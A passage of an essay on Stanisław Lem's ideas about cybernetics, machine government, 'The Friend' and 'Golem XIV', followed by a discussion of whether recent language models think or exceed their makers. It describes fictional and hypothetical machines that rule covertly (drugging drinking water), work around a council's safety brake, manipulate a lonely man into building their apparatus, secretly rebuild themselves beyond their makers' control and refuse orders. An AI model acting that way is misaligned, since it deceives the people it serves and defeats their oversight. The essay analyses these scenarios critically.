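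Lem gave no numbers, but it is easy to add some. Suppose that half the capes are pale and half are dark, that a child in a dark cape is twice as likely to get through, and that after each run someone copies the surviving packets to replace the lost ones. The ratio of dark capes to pale ones then doubles with every run:

| Runs completed | Dark capes for each pale one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 |
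| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 |

After five runs the capes match the walls almost perfectly, although nobody has measured the colour of the walls or told anyone to wear grey. The capes now carry information about the corridor. The children also learn to run fast and keep low, but they pass on only the packet, so this knowledge disappears with them.

Then a mistake at the factory produces a few spotted capes. They are easy targets and soon vanish. But if someone has covered the walls with spotted paper, the spotted capes are the safest and take over within a few runs, so the change in surroundings has turned an error into useful information.

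### Farming theories

In nature, whatever is best at surviving survives. On Lem's farm, whatever best represents some part of the world would survive. He described the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Chemists prepare several trillion large molecules that grow and change. The changes in each molecule stand for the successive states of some real process, such as the movements of a group of planets.
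2. An instrument observes the real process and produces a second set of molecules, which encode the state it has actually reached.
3. The two sets mix. A growing molecule that has predicted the state correctly fits one of the instrument's molecules and sticks to it, as an antibody sticks to its target. It goes on to the next round, and the others drop out.
4. After many rounds, the molecules that remain are working models of the whole process. The farmers do the same for other processes of the same kind.
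5. A second generation of molecules then grows to model the first. Each leaves out different details. Those that still predict correctly have left out only details that do not matter.

The survivors of the last step serve as a theory because they correctly predict a whole class of processes, even though nobody has written an equation. Lem suggested using them on problems such as the motion of five bodies that all attract one another, for which mathematicians have no general formula.

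Ashby had proposed a more extreme version. He pointed out that the random collisions of air molecules, read as binary code, produce the binomial theorem hundreds of thousands of times a second in every cubic centimetre. New ideas are therefore easy to produce, and only selection matters. Lem answered that the valuable messages are mixed up with billions of meaningless ones. This is a serious difficulty, because there are about 10³⁰ possible messages of only a hundred binary digits, and a selector that had to examine them one at a time would never finish. Lem preferred to begin with a moderate amount of variety, in molecules that already developed in an orderly way, which was more practical.

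The game with the capes illustrates a weakness in Lem's own plan. A population of dark capes contains a correct "theory" of the corridor only until somebody changes the wallpaper. In the same way, a molecule might leave out a detail that made no difference during the selection but matters later, and the farmers could not easily discover the omission by looking at the molecule. Lem claimed that people would be able to translate the grown theories into a language they understood, but this is hard to reconcile with his argument that theories of complicated things would be too long for anyone to read.

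### Consciousness in the *Dialogues*

An amplifier or a farm would not have to be conscious, and Lem thought that an engineer cares only whether a machine works. He had taken up the question of consciousness in *Dialogues* (1957), a book of conversations between Hylas and Philonous, whose names come from George Berkeley. There he argued that consciousness is a property of a system that one gets to know by being that system. This applies equally to machines and to other people, as in Kolmogorov's argument about solipsism. In *Summa Technologiae* he added that the material makes no difference in principle, and he used Dneprov's stadium story to show why. He agreed with a Soviet cyberneticist who had replied to Dneprov that if all of humanity passed signals to one another like the neurons of a single brain, the whole would think, though no participant would know what it was thinking. Lem said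 that even a machine made of string or slightly rotten apples would be intelligent if it worked as a brain does, but he did not believe that anyone could build one. The argument removes a prejudice in favour of nerve cells, but it also makes it impossible to confirm that any particular machine is conscious. Majewski (2018), in *Between an Animal and a Machine*, concludes that Lem wanted the *Dialogues* to base a whole theory of human beings on cybernetics, but could not finish it coherently because he saw the contradictions himself.

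Lem later used the example of a "Cosmic Gramophone" to examine when a machine becomes intelligent. The device holds a hundred trillion recorded answers and plays whichever one fits the question. To expose it, a caller tells it a joke and later asks it to repeat the joke in its own words. The designer would then have to record answers to whole conversations. Even if callers had only a thousand remarks to choose from, there would be 10¹⁵ possible sequences of five, ten times the number of recordings. So the designer adds a memory, then the ability to recognise the same question in different words, then the ability to reason, and after ten thousand models the machine is intelligent. Lem concluded that no single model in the series was the first to be conscious. This conclusion assumes that the last one is conscious. The example shows more clearly that a machine needs more than stored answers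 to handle open conversation.

### What Lem considered impossible or unlikely

Lem did not expect artificial people, because he saw no use for them, and he did not expect thinking machines to revolt. He regarded the revolt as an old myth about the devil, retold in technical terms, that depends on giving machines human motives. He accepted that very complicated machines might develop some sort of personality, but thought it would be utterly unlike ours and would bring problems that nobody could yet imagine. His argument rules out machines that hate or envy their makers, but not machines like Dneprov's crabs, which killed their inventor without hating him.

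He also listed things that no machine would ever do. None could simulate the history of society person by person from humanity's earliest ancestors, because there would be too many variables. No farm would arrive at a theory of everything. He doubted that purely algorithmic methods could translate well between human languages, because the words of two languages do not correspond one to one. Programs on digital computers now translate very well, so he was wrong about this unless "purely algorithmic" refers only to programs with fixed rules for matching words and grammar.

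Lem was candid about his own proposals, comparing himself to a man who gave lessons in fighting dragons and whose pupil could not find a dragon anywhere. He rated the chances of building an intelligence amplifier in the 1960s as rather slim. He expected information farms only in the distant future, and nobody knew what the molecules would be made of.

### What he took from others

Lem studied medicine and came to cybernetics in Kraków after the war. Mieczysław Choynowski ran a seminar on the sciences there for research assistants at the Jagiellonian University. Polish scholars badly lacked books, so Choynowski wrote to institutions in the United States and Canada asking for them. Lem could not read English, so he taught himself by working through Wiener's *Cybernetics* with a dictionary. He later compared the experience to Champollion deciphering hieroglyphs.

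Lem took the concept of feedback and the comparison of organisms with machines from Wiener. He took the amplifier from Ashby, along with the homeostat, a 1948 machine that restored its own balance when disturbed. Shannon gave him a way to measure information, but the measure ignores whether a message is true. In Lem's example, a fly leaves a smudge on a page and turns "boron is a chemical element" into "moron is a chemical element". The new sentence is less probable, so it contains more information by Shannon's measure, though a chemistry student would learn less from it. The farm therefore also had to select for information that corresponded to the world, which Lem called "structural" information.

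Lem's most important source was the theory of evolution. In *Existential Technologies*, Konior stresses that he greatly admired evolution as an impersonal designer that creates everything without understanding it, but did not consider it a moral example. Evolution is not responsible for the failures it discards, but people who copy its methods will be responsible for theirs. This would hardly matter if they were farming molecules, but it would if they bred conscious machines by trial and error and threw most of them away.

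Majewski reads *Summa Technologiae* as a utopian plan for humanity to take control of its own evolution, one that rests on an unstated faith in human reason. This reading fits the later chapters, in which Lem considers redesigning the human body, but it fits the chapters on intellectronics less well because there he expects people to no longer understand what their machines know.

### Kołakowski's review and Lem's reply

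The philosopher Leszek Kołakowski reviewed the book in the monthly *Twórczość* in November 1964, under the title "Information and Utopia". Leś (2015), in *Summa technologiae odnaleziona w przekładzie* (*Summa Technologiae* Found in Translation), reports that Kołakowski called Lem an outstanding ideologist of technocracy and meant it as a criticism. Leś considers the charge short-sighted because the book warns against handing government to machines.

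But Kołakowski could have found support for it in the opening argument. When there are too few scientists, someone must decide which research to abandon. Lem wrote that the question of whether scientists or politicians should decide "pales into insignificance" beside the danger that they will decide wrongly. People who think citizens should have a say in such choices, even when experts would choose better, will reasonably call this technocratic.

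According to an encyclopedia entry on *Summa Technologiae*, Kołakowski criticized a chapter on art and technology especially harshly, and later editions left it out.

In 1965 the journal *Studia Filozoficzne* held a discussion of the book, in which Wacław Mejbaum attacked the idea of black boxes. Lem was astonished and called this almost a frontal attack on contemporary cybernetics. He admitted that he was not a professional in any of the fields he had written about. According to Leś, Lem had hoped that specialists would argue with his ideas and develop them, but they mostly corrected his terms and methods. Lem later complained that the book had sunk without a trace. That was an exaggeration, given the debate and several new editions, but a complete English translation did not appear until 2013.

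Lem answered Kołakowski in a 1991 essay, "Thirty Years Later". Kołakowski had recently republished the review in a collection of his scattered writings without revising his opinion, and Lem did not forgive him. By then engineers were building virtual reality, which Lem had described in 1964 as "phantomatics", and he was bitter that the American writer Howard Rheingold had received a large advance for a book about it. Virtual reality was good evidence against anyone who had dismissed Lem's forecasts as fantasy, but it had no bearing on the charge of technocracy, which was about who should be in charge of new technology. In the same essay, which Brown quotes, Lem conceded that while writing his 1964 book he had not been "entirely sure what I was trying to accomplish".

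## Lem on living under machines wiser than their makers

Lem did not want machines to govern, although Kołakowski called him an ideologist of technocracy. In *Summa Technologiae* he asked what would happen if a black box took charge of a factory, and then of a whole economy. He concluded that government by machine was "possible yet undesirable", and his reasons do not depend on the machine wanting power.

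Lem began with a proposal by the British management theorist Stafford Beer, who wanted to give a steel mill an electronic "brain", modelled on a living organism, that would reorganise the mill whenever supplies, demand or costs changed. But an organism's only measure of value is its own survival, so Lem asked whether the mill might devour its competitors, or turn itself into a plastics factory if the world stopped needing steel. Beer left such questions to a board of owners. Lem replied that the brain would already be making moral decisions whenever it cut pay or laid off workers. It would no longer regulate itself if it had to consult the board each time, but without that check it might do its job so well that it bankrupted every rival and wrecked the national economy.

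Including labour laws in the program would help the mill's own workers, but the brain might then put more pressure on rival firms or foreign producers. It could not warn anyone, because it would not know whom it was harming.

### The economic ruler and its safety brake

The obvious remedy is a higher machine that supervises the factory machines. Lem called rule by such a machine "electrocracy". He expected it to start out ignorant and learn from its mistakes, perhaps after making millions of people miserable. But he worried more about what it would do once it governed well.

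Suppose the machine has to keep living standards high, and it calculates that population growth will lower them in thirty years. It also learns of a harmless chemical that makes women fertile on only a few days a year. The simplest solution is to put the chemical in the drinking water and tell nobody, since people who knew would drink from wells. Lem calls this "cryptocracy", or hidden rule, in which the governed know only what they need in order to play their part. This is no problem for the parts of a machine or an organism, but people want to know what is happening to their society as a whole. Konior defines the word more broadly, as deferring too much responsibility to machines. These meanings differ, because a government could leave every decision to a computer and still publish them all.

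Lem considered two safeguards. The program could require the machine to announce every change it planned, and a human council could stop any change with a "safety brake". The council would certainly stop the plan for the water supply. But few cases would be so clear, and a council that used the brake too often would make the machine's regulation an illusion. Lem also doubted that the council would represent everyone. He thought an American council would block free health care and pensions.

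A machine stopped by the brake several times would look for less direct methods. In Lem's best example, a medicine against tooth decay causes a genetic mutation that is harmless by itself but reduces fertility when combined with another mutation, caused by a medicine against baldness. The machine has no information about genes. It finds only that births fall where people use the tooth medicine, and it reports this to the council. The council's scientists test the medicine on animals and find no effect, because the animals have not been given the baldness medicine. The machine, which has kept nothing secret, then promotes the tooth medicine.

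This is a strong argument against relying on disclosure, because a machine can disclose only what it has found out. It is a weaker argument against clever machines, since one that understood genetics could have warned the council. People also make such mistakes without computers, as Lem acknowledged by mentioning thalidomide, the sedative that caused birth defects. The machine is especially dangerous because it keeps proposing plans. If the council recognises nine out of ten harmful plans and the machine proposes twenty harmful ones, the council has only about a 12 per cent chance of stopping them all.

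Lem also argued that even a machine with no such faults might serve a society's goals perfectly at first and later work against them, because those goals change. He was happy for machines to handle particular economic tasks and to simulate the effects of policies, as long as people made the decisions.

### Advice that nobody can check

Later in the book Lem doubted that it would be enough for people to keep making the decisions. He imagined machines that only give advice. As economies grow more complicated, each region needs a machine to coordinate production and trade, and people have to settle the conflicts between these machines. When the conflicts are too complicated for them, they consult other machines, and if those disagree, Lem thought, they can only toss a coin. He argued that a coordinating machine is worth building only if it can handle more variables than a person, but then no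 person can judge its results.

Lem dismissed the idea of a law against machines too complex for their controllers to check, because he thought a growing economy would force people to break it. He also thought people could not easily turn the machines off. A medieval city needed only food and water, but a power cut had recently stopped Manhattan's lifts and subway trains.

The people in charge could still overrule the machine, but they would then find that its plan would have worked better. After several painful lessons, Lem wrote, humanity might become "a well-behaved child" that always takes good advice, which would give the machine control it had not sought.

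The people in this story are sensible to trust an adviser who is usually right, but a good record covers only the results that have already appeared. Lem suggested that a policy that brought prosperity might also, a hundred years later, cause every sixth child to be born with a short tail. Until then, the policy's results could look excellent every year.

Here, as with the theories too long to read, Lem overlooked that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 may take many divisions, but anyone can check in a minute that 83 × 97 is right. Economic advice can seldom be checked so cleanly, though parts of it may be.

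The coin toss is not inevitable either. Lem explained that the machines would give different advice because they weighed conflicting interests differently. If so, choosing between them is a political decision, which people can make sensibly if they know the weights. People could not learn the weights from Lem's black boxes, so his argument is stronger against advisers whose reasoning nobody can inspect than against advisers that are merely cleverer than we are. His argument also counts against a remark of his that Konior quotes, that "the only answer to technology is another technology", because every machine that checks a machine needs checking too.

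### "The Friend" and "Golem XIV"

Lem's fiction includes a machine that wants power. In "The Friend", the story that Kolmogorov enjoyed, a shy and lonely man called Harden asks a young radio amateur for electrical parts on behalf of a friend he will not name. The friend is a huge computer that plans to take power over humanity and needs people to build its apparatus. A few years later, Lem rejected as a myth the idea that a machine could have a human appetite for power. The story's practical point does not depend on that idea. Locking a machine in a building is a poor safeguard if it can talk to people, especially lonely ones.

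"Golem XIV" describes the opposite case. In *Imaginary Magnitude*, Lem presents it as a computer's lectures, with introductions by people who dealt with the machine. The Pentagon wants a machine strategist cleverer than any general. Its engineers cannot design such a mind directly, so they breed sixty-five generations of programs on a national network. They build in loyalty to the nation and obedience to the president, as evolution built in the sex drive, instead of teaching the machines ethics as one teaches a child. The aim is to keep any machine from arguing itself out of that loyalty or obedience.

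A professor called Patch warns that a sufficiently intelligent computer could question every value built into it and get round any command it could not openly oppose. Officials ridicule him, and a computer built to have "unimpeachable morals" passes all its tests. Then Golem XII refuses to work with a general after assessing his intelligence, and its owners dismantle it. Golem XIV announces that it has no interest in American supremacy, and does not relent when its owners threaten to dismantle it too. A more powerful machine, Honest Annie, stops answering. The government has spent $276 billion on what one observer calls "a set of luminal philosophers" (the machines compute with light).

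A witness at the inquiry concludes that the highest intelligence cannot be the humblest slave. This doesn't follow, because being able to question a value is not a reason to give it up. Parents who learn that evolution gave them their love for their children go on loving them. Golem needs a motive stronger than its loyalty, and Lem gives it a curiosity that nothing can restrain. The tests in the story are a better warning than the witness's argument, because they show only how a weaker machine behaved, and the engineers relied on them when they built stronger ones.

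One of the introductions, which defends the Pentagon, accuses Golem of gradually rebuilding itself until its makers could no longer control it, and of telling nobody. Golem admits this, comparing itself to Daedalus, who did not tell King Minos what feathers and wax could do. Creve, a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which houses Golem after the scandal, thinks trying to enslave the machine was far worse. Creve may be right about the morality, but that does not make Golem safe. Creve also assures readers that such machines have no interest in power and so will not take over, but then admits that nobody understands Golem any better than on the day it came into existence.

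### A ladder with missing rungs

In its first lecture, Golem tells its audience that there is no single intelligence, only intelligences of different orders. It says a mind cannot see its own limits, and compares such a mind to a traveller who can circle the globe forever without reaching an edge, though an observer outside can see that the globe is finite. Golem claims to see human thought from outside in this way, from a few levels higher. It does not know whether there is a highest level. Known physics sets a limit, but Golem thinks it might be possible to change the physics.

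The levels of intelligence are far apart. In a later lecture, Golem explains that when the gap between two minds becomes very large, the stronger can no longer tell the weaker anything about the matters that concern it most. Golem itself has waited in vain for enlightenment from above. Some of the scientists at MIT place Honest Annie one level above Golem.

Golem illustrates the human predicament with a fable about a signpost, which warns that travelers who turn left will lose their heads, those who turn right will perish, and there is no way back. If people accept gifts from a higher intelligence, they will get the results without the understanding and become children who never grow up. If they insist on understanding, they must give up their bodies and brains, because the brain is already close to the limit of what its material allows, and the natural human being, *Homo naturalis*, will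 disappear. They could also stay where they are, but they would feel like prisoners once they knew about the other roads.

The left-hand road is the situation of the people in *Summa Technologiae* who take a machine's advice, and the right-hand road is the redesign of the human species, which Majewski considers the book's main project.

Golem does not prove that gaps between minds exist, and some of the difference between it and its audience is only speed. It thinks more than a million times faster than a person, so an hour of its thought would take a person at least 114 years. People could not follow that in practice, even if each step were simple. If the difference were one of kind, no amount of time, writing or teaching would help. Golem says that it is, but also that it cannot fit the proofs into human language and must simply assert its conclusions, so its listeners have to take the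 claim on trust.

Golem does not necessarily speak for Lem. On Lem.pl's *Golem XIV* page, Lem says he shares many of Golem's views on the "accidental creation of man", though Golem expresses them with more emphasis and pathos. His remark covers Golem's account of human evolution, but not necessarily its predictions about what will happen next.

### Is Golem a forecast?

Scholars now often read the story alongside theories of the singularity, a point at which machine intelligence outgrows human intelligence and the future becomes impossible to predict. In *Rozum wyzwolony. Golem XIV jako przykład osobliwości technologicznej* (Reason Liberated: Golem XIV as an Example of the Technological Singularity), Owczarek interprets it as showing how an ordinary computer could become a conscious superintelligence. Palm compares Golem's forecast with several versions of the theory and finds that each fits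 only under certain conditions, and that the version about the limits of forecasting fits best. Palm also points out that Golem's two roads might cross or merge, which Golem did not consider. For example, people might use a machine's gifts to improve their own minds until they could understand more of those gifts.

In one respect the story fits the singularity badly, because the world goes on much as before after a superhuman mind appears. Six years after Golem begins to lecture, the newspapers have lost interest, politicians have more pressing concerns, and hardly anyone but philosophers and theologians writes about it.

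This is possible only because Golem wants so little from anyone. It promises that if people decide to smash the thinking machine, it "will not even defend itself". Golem therefore doesn't support the argument that superhuman machines will come into conflict with people. But its passivity is odd in a machine with boundless curiosity, which would have good reason to seek more electricity and equipment, and to prevent its own destruction, since it can't learn anything once dismantled. Lem spares Golem the choice by giving it a comfortable home at MIT. Golem also secretly rebuilds itself, which suggests that it would protect its freedom to think if it had to.

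Lem could have written an ending in which it did, and the premises would have allowed it, so the story is no better evidence than Dneprov's of what such machines are likely to do. The critic Jerzy Jarzębski, whom Joanna Zylinska cites in her introduction to the English translation of Lem's *Summa Technologiae*, finds a logical weakness in the belief, present in both Lem's fiction and his essays, that reason can develop without limit. Golem is more cautious and admits that there may be a limit.

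Lem eventually stopped writing fiction and wrote about the same subjects in essays. *Kybernétés’ Skeptical Shadow*, an article for the centenary of his birth, looks for the reasons in his own statements and in the philosophy he read. His argument about advice never needed a plot, because it applies to any machine, whatever its character, whose recommendations are usually good and too complicated to check.

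### What makers owe the minds they make

Lem also considered the reverse situation, in which people are the higher intelligence. In *Summa Technologiae*, he suggested creating thinking beings and a world for them inside a computer to find out what religions they would invent. Researchers could limit the beings' bodies and see what kind of perfect afterlife they imagined to make up for those limits. They could also keep the beings from knowing that they would die. Lem discussed this as a research method and did not ask whether anyone had the right to do it.

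Yet a few pages later, Lem recognized that if a machine is conscious, scrapping it because repairs cost too much destroys a person. Gansovsky would later judge such cases by a machine's social history, but Lem relied on conversation, as he did with his Cosmic Gramophone. A plea for its life doesn't prove that a machine is conscious, since a record can play the same plea.

He returned to the experiment in "Non Serviam" ("I will not serve", 1971), a review of an imaginary book by a Professor Dobb, who has created a society of such beings. They do not know he exists, and they argue about whether anyone made them. One of them reasons that a just creator who left his existence in doubt could not punish people for doubting it, and that they owe him no service.

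Dobb, who is listening, agrees. He could enlarge the computer and reward believers with an afterlife, but he thinks that having made them gives him no claim to their love or obedience. He still has power over them, and Lem shows that this power depends little on his good intentions. The university pays for the electricity and will one day want to end the experiment. Dobb intends to delay this for as long as he can, and does not think he deserves praise for it.

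## Does behaviour prove thought, and can a machine exceed its makers?

Lem's Professor Dobb never doubts that the beings in his computer think, because he can listen to them argue. Kolmogorov would have agreed with him, but Dneprov and Ilyenkov would have wanted to know more than what the beings said. The disagreement was hypothetical then, because no machine could hold a conversation about anything difficult. Today's machines can, and they have also produced much evidence on the other main dispute, whether a machine can do more than people put into it.

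### Putting language models to Kolmogorov's test

Kolmogorov proposed counting a system as thinking if one can intelligently discuss the problems of science or literature with it. Scott Aaronson, who studies how much computation different problems require, had such a discussion in 2025 with GPT-5, an OpenAI model. In his account, quoted in Willison (2025), the model gave a wrong answer, Aaronson explained how he knew it was wrong, and the model gave a better one. He wrote that a few rounds of this were "much like interacting with a grad student or colleague". Aaronson still thought that the model almost certainly could not write a good research paper by itself.

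That judgement lasted about a year. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes a new paper by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song on finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that joins every point of a network. The paper gives a method that makes no random choices and takes time proportional to the size of the network, which theorists had wanted for decades. The three researchers credit an AI model with all the main ideas, and themselves with checking and simplifying them.

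The best language models of 2026 therefore meet Kolmogorov's criterion for thinking as he worded it. He never said how good the discussion has to be, so anyone can raise the standard, but a standard for discussing mathematics that excluded these models would exclude most people too. Discussions of literature are harder to judge because nobody can check an interpretation of a novel the way they can check a proof.

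Models have recently solved problems that nobody had solved before, so they cannot have been playing back stored answers. Kolmogorov's song machine, by contrast, copied from its collection, and Lem's Cosmic Gramophone played recordings.

### Why Dneprov and Ilyenkov would be unmoved

The players in Dneprov's stadium produced a translation that none of them understood. A crowd could run a language model the same way, since it also works by simple arithmetic. If a model needed a trillion multiplications for each word, and each of the 1,400 delegates did one a second, a single word would take them nearly 23 years. In principle, though, they could produce a new theorem without knowing what it was about. Better output from machines therefore neither strengthens nor weakens Dneprov's 1961 argument.

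Ivashchuk defends Ilyenkov's position in *Artificial Intelligence as a perennial issue in philosophy* (2025). She accepts that language models pass Turing's test but denies that they think, partly because a model gets steadily worse if it trains on its own output or that of similar models. Researchers call this decline "model autophagy disorder". It is good evidence that the models depend on human writing. But by Ilyenkov's own account, a person cut off from everyone else would not think either, so the decline does not distinguish machines from people. It is also avoidable in some subjects. For example, a model can train on only those of its own proofs that a checking program accepts.

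Ivashchuk's other reason comes from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who ranked kinds of learning. At the simplest level, a learner corrects its choices within a given set of options; at the middle level, it changes the set; and at the highest, it revises the whole system that its sets of options come from. Ivashchuk thinks that a learner reaches the highest level only when a contradiction it cannot escape forces it to, and that machine learning imitates the middle level.

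One could test this claim if she described something only a learner at the highest level could do. Instead she argues that a neural network cannot think in the proper sense because it is not alive, whereas a living learner has to get through the contradiction and survive. She adds that the lack of a body is not the problem, since every network depends on hardware that somebody has to pay for. Putting the model in a robot would therefore not change her mind, and neither would anything else a lifeless machine did.

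### What evidence can settle

If Kolmogorov, Dneprov and Ilyenkov had a complete record of everything a model does and every number inside it, they could settle whether it looks up stored answers, whether its conversation breaks down on unfamiliar subjects, and how quickly it deteriorates without fresh human writing. Researchers have already answered some of these empirical questions.

The three men would still disagree about whether something without needs or a social life deserves to be called a thinker. That disagreement is about the meaning of a word, like the one Tondl described over whether machines translate. Gáspár's joke about the aeroplane that does not fly targets people who settle such a question by definition and then present the answer as a discovery. It also applies to Kolmogorov, because a purely functional definition decides the question in advance, though he was open about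 this and began his thesis with "if".

For most of history, the word "thinking" caused little trouble because the same beings solved problems, lived among others and had experiences, so nobody had to decide which of these it referred to. Language models solve problems very well but take only a limited part in social life. Anyone who says that these models think, or that they don't, should therefore specify which of the three they mean.

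Whether a model has experiences, by contrast, does not depend on what we call it, and even the complete record might not reveal the answer. No theory of which physical processes produce experience is generally accepted. A model's descriptions of itself are also poor evidence, because it has learned from millions of human descriptions of pleasure, boredom and pain and could produce more of them whether or not it felt anything. Kolmogorov could tell what a cat wanted by watching it, but a cat does not learn its behaviour from human descriptions of wanting.

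### Four predictions

The claim that a machine can do only what people put into it is easier to test, because its defenders made predictions. Some failed early. In 1955 the French physiologist Cossa wrote that a machine could not go beyond a framework fixed in advance, learn, pass from the concrete to the abstract, or exercise criticism. By 1968 Berg and colleagues considered most of this groundless. Other predictions took longer to test:

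| Prediction | Who made it | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines will never replace the brain, which develops without limit through creative work | Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov, 1955 | Wrong about creative work in mathematics |
| Purely algorithmic methods will not translate well between human languages | Lem, 1964 | Wrong, unless "algorithmic" means fixed rules for words and grammar |
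| What nobody can describe formally, nobody can pass to a machine | Kolman, who allowed that the limit might be temporary | Wrong |
| No machine sets itself a problem that its constructors did not set | Kolman | Wrong about the steps within a task, still mostly right about the tasks |

### Creative work

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released an AI-written proof of a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another a few hours later. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the permanent and the determinant. The permanent is the sum of all the products that can be made by multiplying one number from each row, with no two from the same column. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign in front of half the products. If the rows are *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the permanent is *ad* + *bc* and the determinant is *ad* − *bc*.

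The minus signs allow a shortcut that lets computers find determinants quickly. Nobody knew a comparable shortcut for the permanent, which for a table with only 20 rows is the sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no such shortcut exists, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications needed for a table with *n* rows grows faster than *n*², *n*³ or any other fixed power of *n*.

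Anthropic's proof shows that the number grows at least as fast as *n* raised to a power proportional to (log *n*)^(1/3). This power grows with the table, so it eventually exceeds any fixed power. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 1/4 in place of 1/3. Zhang (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (Two AI Companies Publish Proofs of "VP ≠ VNP" on the Same Day) that an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found the proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

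It is hard to say that people had put this proof into the machine. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that specialists had built a research programme on algebraic geometry to separate the permanent from the determinant. Anthropic's proof uses essentially none of it. The proof splits the problem into two cases and settles one of them by diagonalisation, which Aaronson calls the oldest trick in the book. So Claude combined human-made tools in a way that nobody had found in more than forty years, and a great deal of human creative work also combines existing tools in new ways.

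Kolmogorov's argument about large numbers shows that a machine also could not have found the proof by trying every possible one. Claude somehow narrowed the search to a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

An even clearer case came the next day. OpenAI's AI had already found a way to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices (tables of numbers) in a number of steps that grows roughly as *n*^(9/4), and it now proved that no method can do better. For *n* = 1,000, the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, while *n*^(9/4) is about 5.6 million. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the true exponent was 2. A machine that could only return what people had put into it would be expected to give that answer.

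People still make the old objection in a milder, more testable form. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow writes that AI will not by itself come up with the new techniques needed to settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. A month later, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he still told readers not to expect a solution from AI soon. Aaronson feels that such a solution is not far off.

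Fortnow may be right, but he admits that he underestimated computers in 2022. He thought they were a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and he did not imagine that they would be finding proofs themselves within five years. If AI does fail to resolve P versus NP, it will have failed at a problem that no human has solved either.

### Learning instead of describing

Kolman's argument about formal description assumes that someone must describe an ability before a machine can have it. Language was a good example for his side. In the 1961 lecture, Kolmogorov called its use more intuitive than logical and said that it "yields poorly to exact description".

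The builders of language models instead described a way of learning. The model receives a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. A program looks up the word that actually comes next and calculates the error as −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to that word. It then adjusts each of the model's billions of numbers by a small amount in the direction that reduces the error. The program repeats this across an enormous collection of text.

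A sentence might begin "The keys to the cabinet" and continue with "are". If the model gave "are" a probability of 1/8, the error is 3. After many more sentences, the probability might reach 1/2, which lowers the error to 1. To do well on sentences like this, the model has to connect the verb with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer, but nobody has to tell it that verbs exist.

(Ivashchuk gets this wrong. She writes that the rules of language go into the model at the very beginning and that it keeps referring back to them. Her picture of AI as a machine that only draws consequences from given rules depends partly on this mistake.)

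Kolman's claim could mean two things. He may have meant that people cannot write down how they use language, which is still true but does not stop a machine from learning to use it from examples. Or he may have meant that no formal description of the ability exists. That would be a real barrier, but a trained model is a formal description of how to produce good prose, consisting of a very long list of numbers and the rules for combining them. No person could have written this description, and hardly anyone can read it. Von Neumann's wiring diagram of the brain's visual centre would have been a description of the same sort.

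This kind of learning still needs a way to score the result. A prediction about text can be compared with the actual next word, and a program can check a proof. Someone has to be able to recognise success, even if nobody can explain how to achieve it. When success is unclear for months or years, there is much less to learn from.

Present models do seem weaker there. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an August 2026 account by researchers of their own experiment, notes that agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) had made progress mainly where success was easy to verify. The researchers therefore gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, whose answers no model could have read, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to investigate them. The agents could not yet do this kind of research. Two papers are a small sample, and agents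 have improved quickly since, but the result fits the idea that the hard part is knowing whether an answer is good.

### Problems of its own

Glushkov and Feldbaum were right that machines set themselves smaller problems in order to solve a large one, and machines now do this on a very large scale. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely by itself, wrote a computer-checkable version of the proof in 11 days, stating and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. But a researcher, Tianyi Peng, decided that Claude should attempt Fermat's theorem.

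The same division of labour appears elsewhere. The physicist Matt von Hippel challenged AI companies to carry out a calculation that had seemed out of reach, and his *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026) reports that Claude did it within a month. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) describes how a mathematician on Anthropic's staff worked with the company's AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859. In October OpenAI published solutions to 372 open problems. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, points out that these were under 10 per cent of the problems "given to it", so the machine must have been given more than 3,700 and found no solution to most of them. People had chosen the problems in all these cases.

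AI companies give a similar account of their own laboratories. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas are worth pursuing. OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is a system that comes up with research questions itself, according to Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans* (2026).

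The agents often fail even at well-defined tasks. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports figures that OpenAI published in November. OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75 per cent of those that required writing complex code for running finished models.

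These reports show who chooses the research problems, but they are weaker evidence about who could choose them. A company may leave the choice to its staff because its models choose badly or because it wants to stay in control, and OpenAI says that preserving human control is a condition for going further. To find out whether models can choose well, one would have to let them choose and see whether their problems were worth solving.

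Kolman's objection still holds in part, because people choose how to train a model and most of the tasks it works on. But he was wrong to infer that the results could contain nothing new. A doctoral student often gets both an education and a problem from a supervisor, and we still say that the student proved the theorem, although the student, unlike the model, can usually drop the problem and find another one.

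## Does the danger lie in the machine or in society?

Soviet authors usually blamed any harm done by machines on the people who chose the machines' tasks, and they had capitalists in mind. This view is natural if people still choose most of those tasks. Norbert Wiener thought it was too simple, because a machine could do exactly what its owner asked and still ruin the owner.

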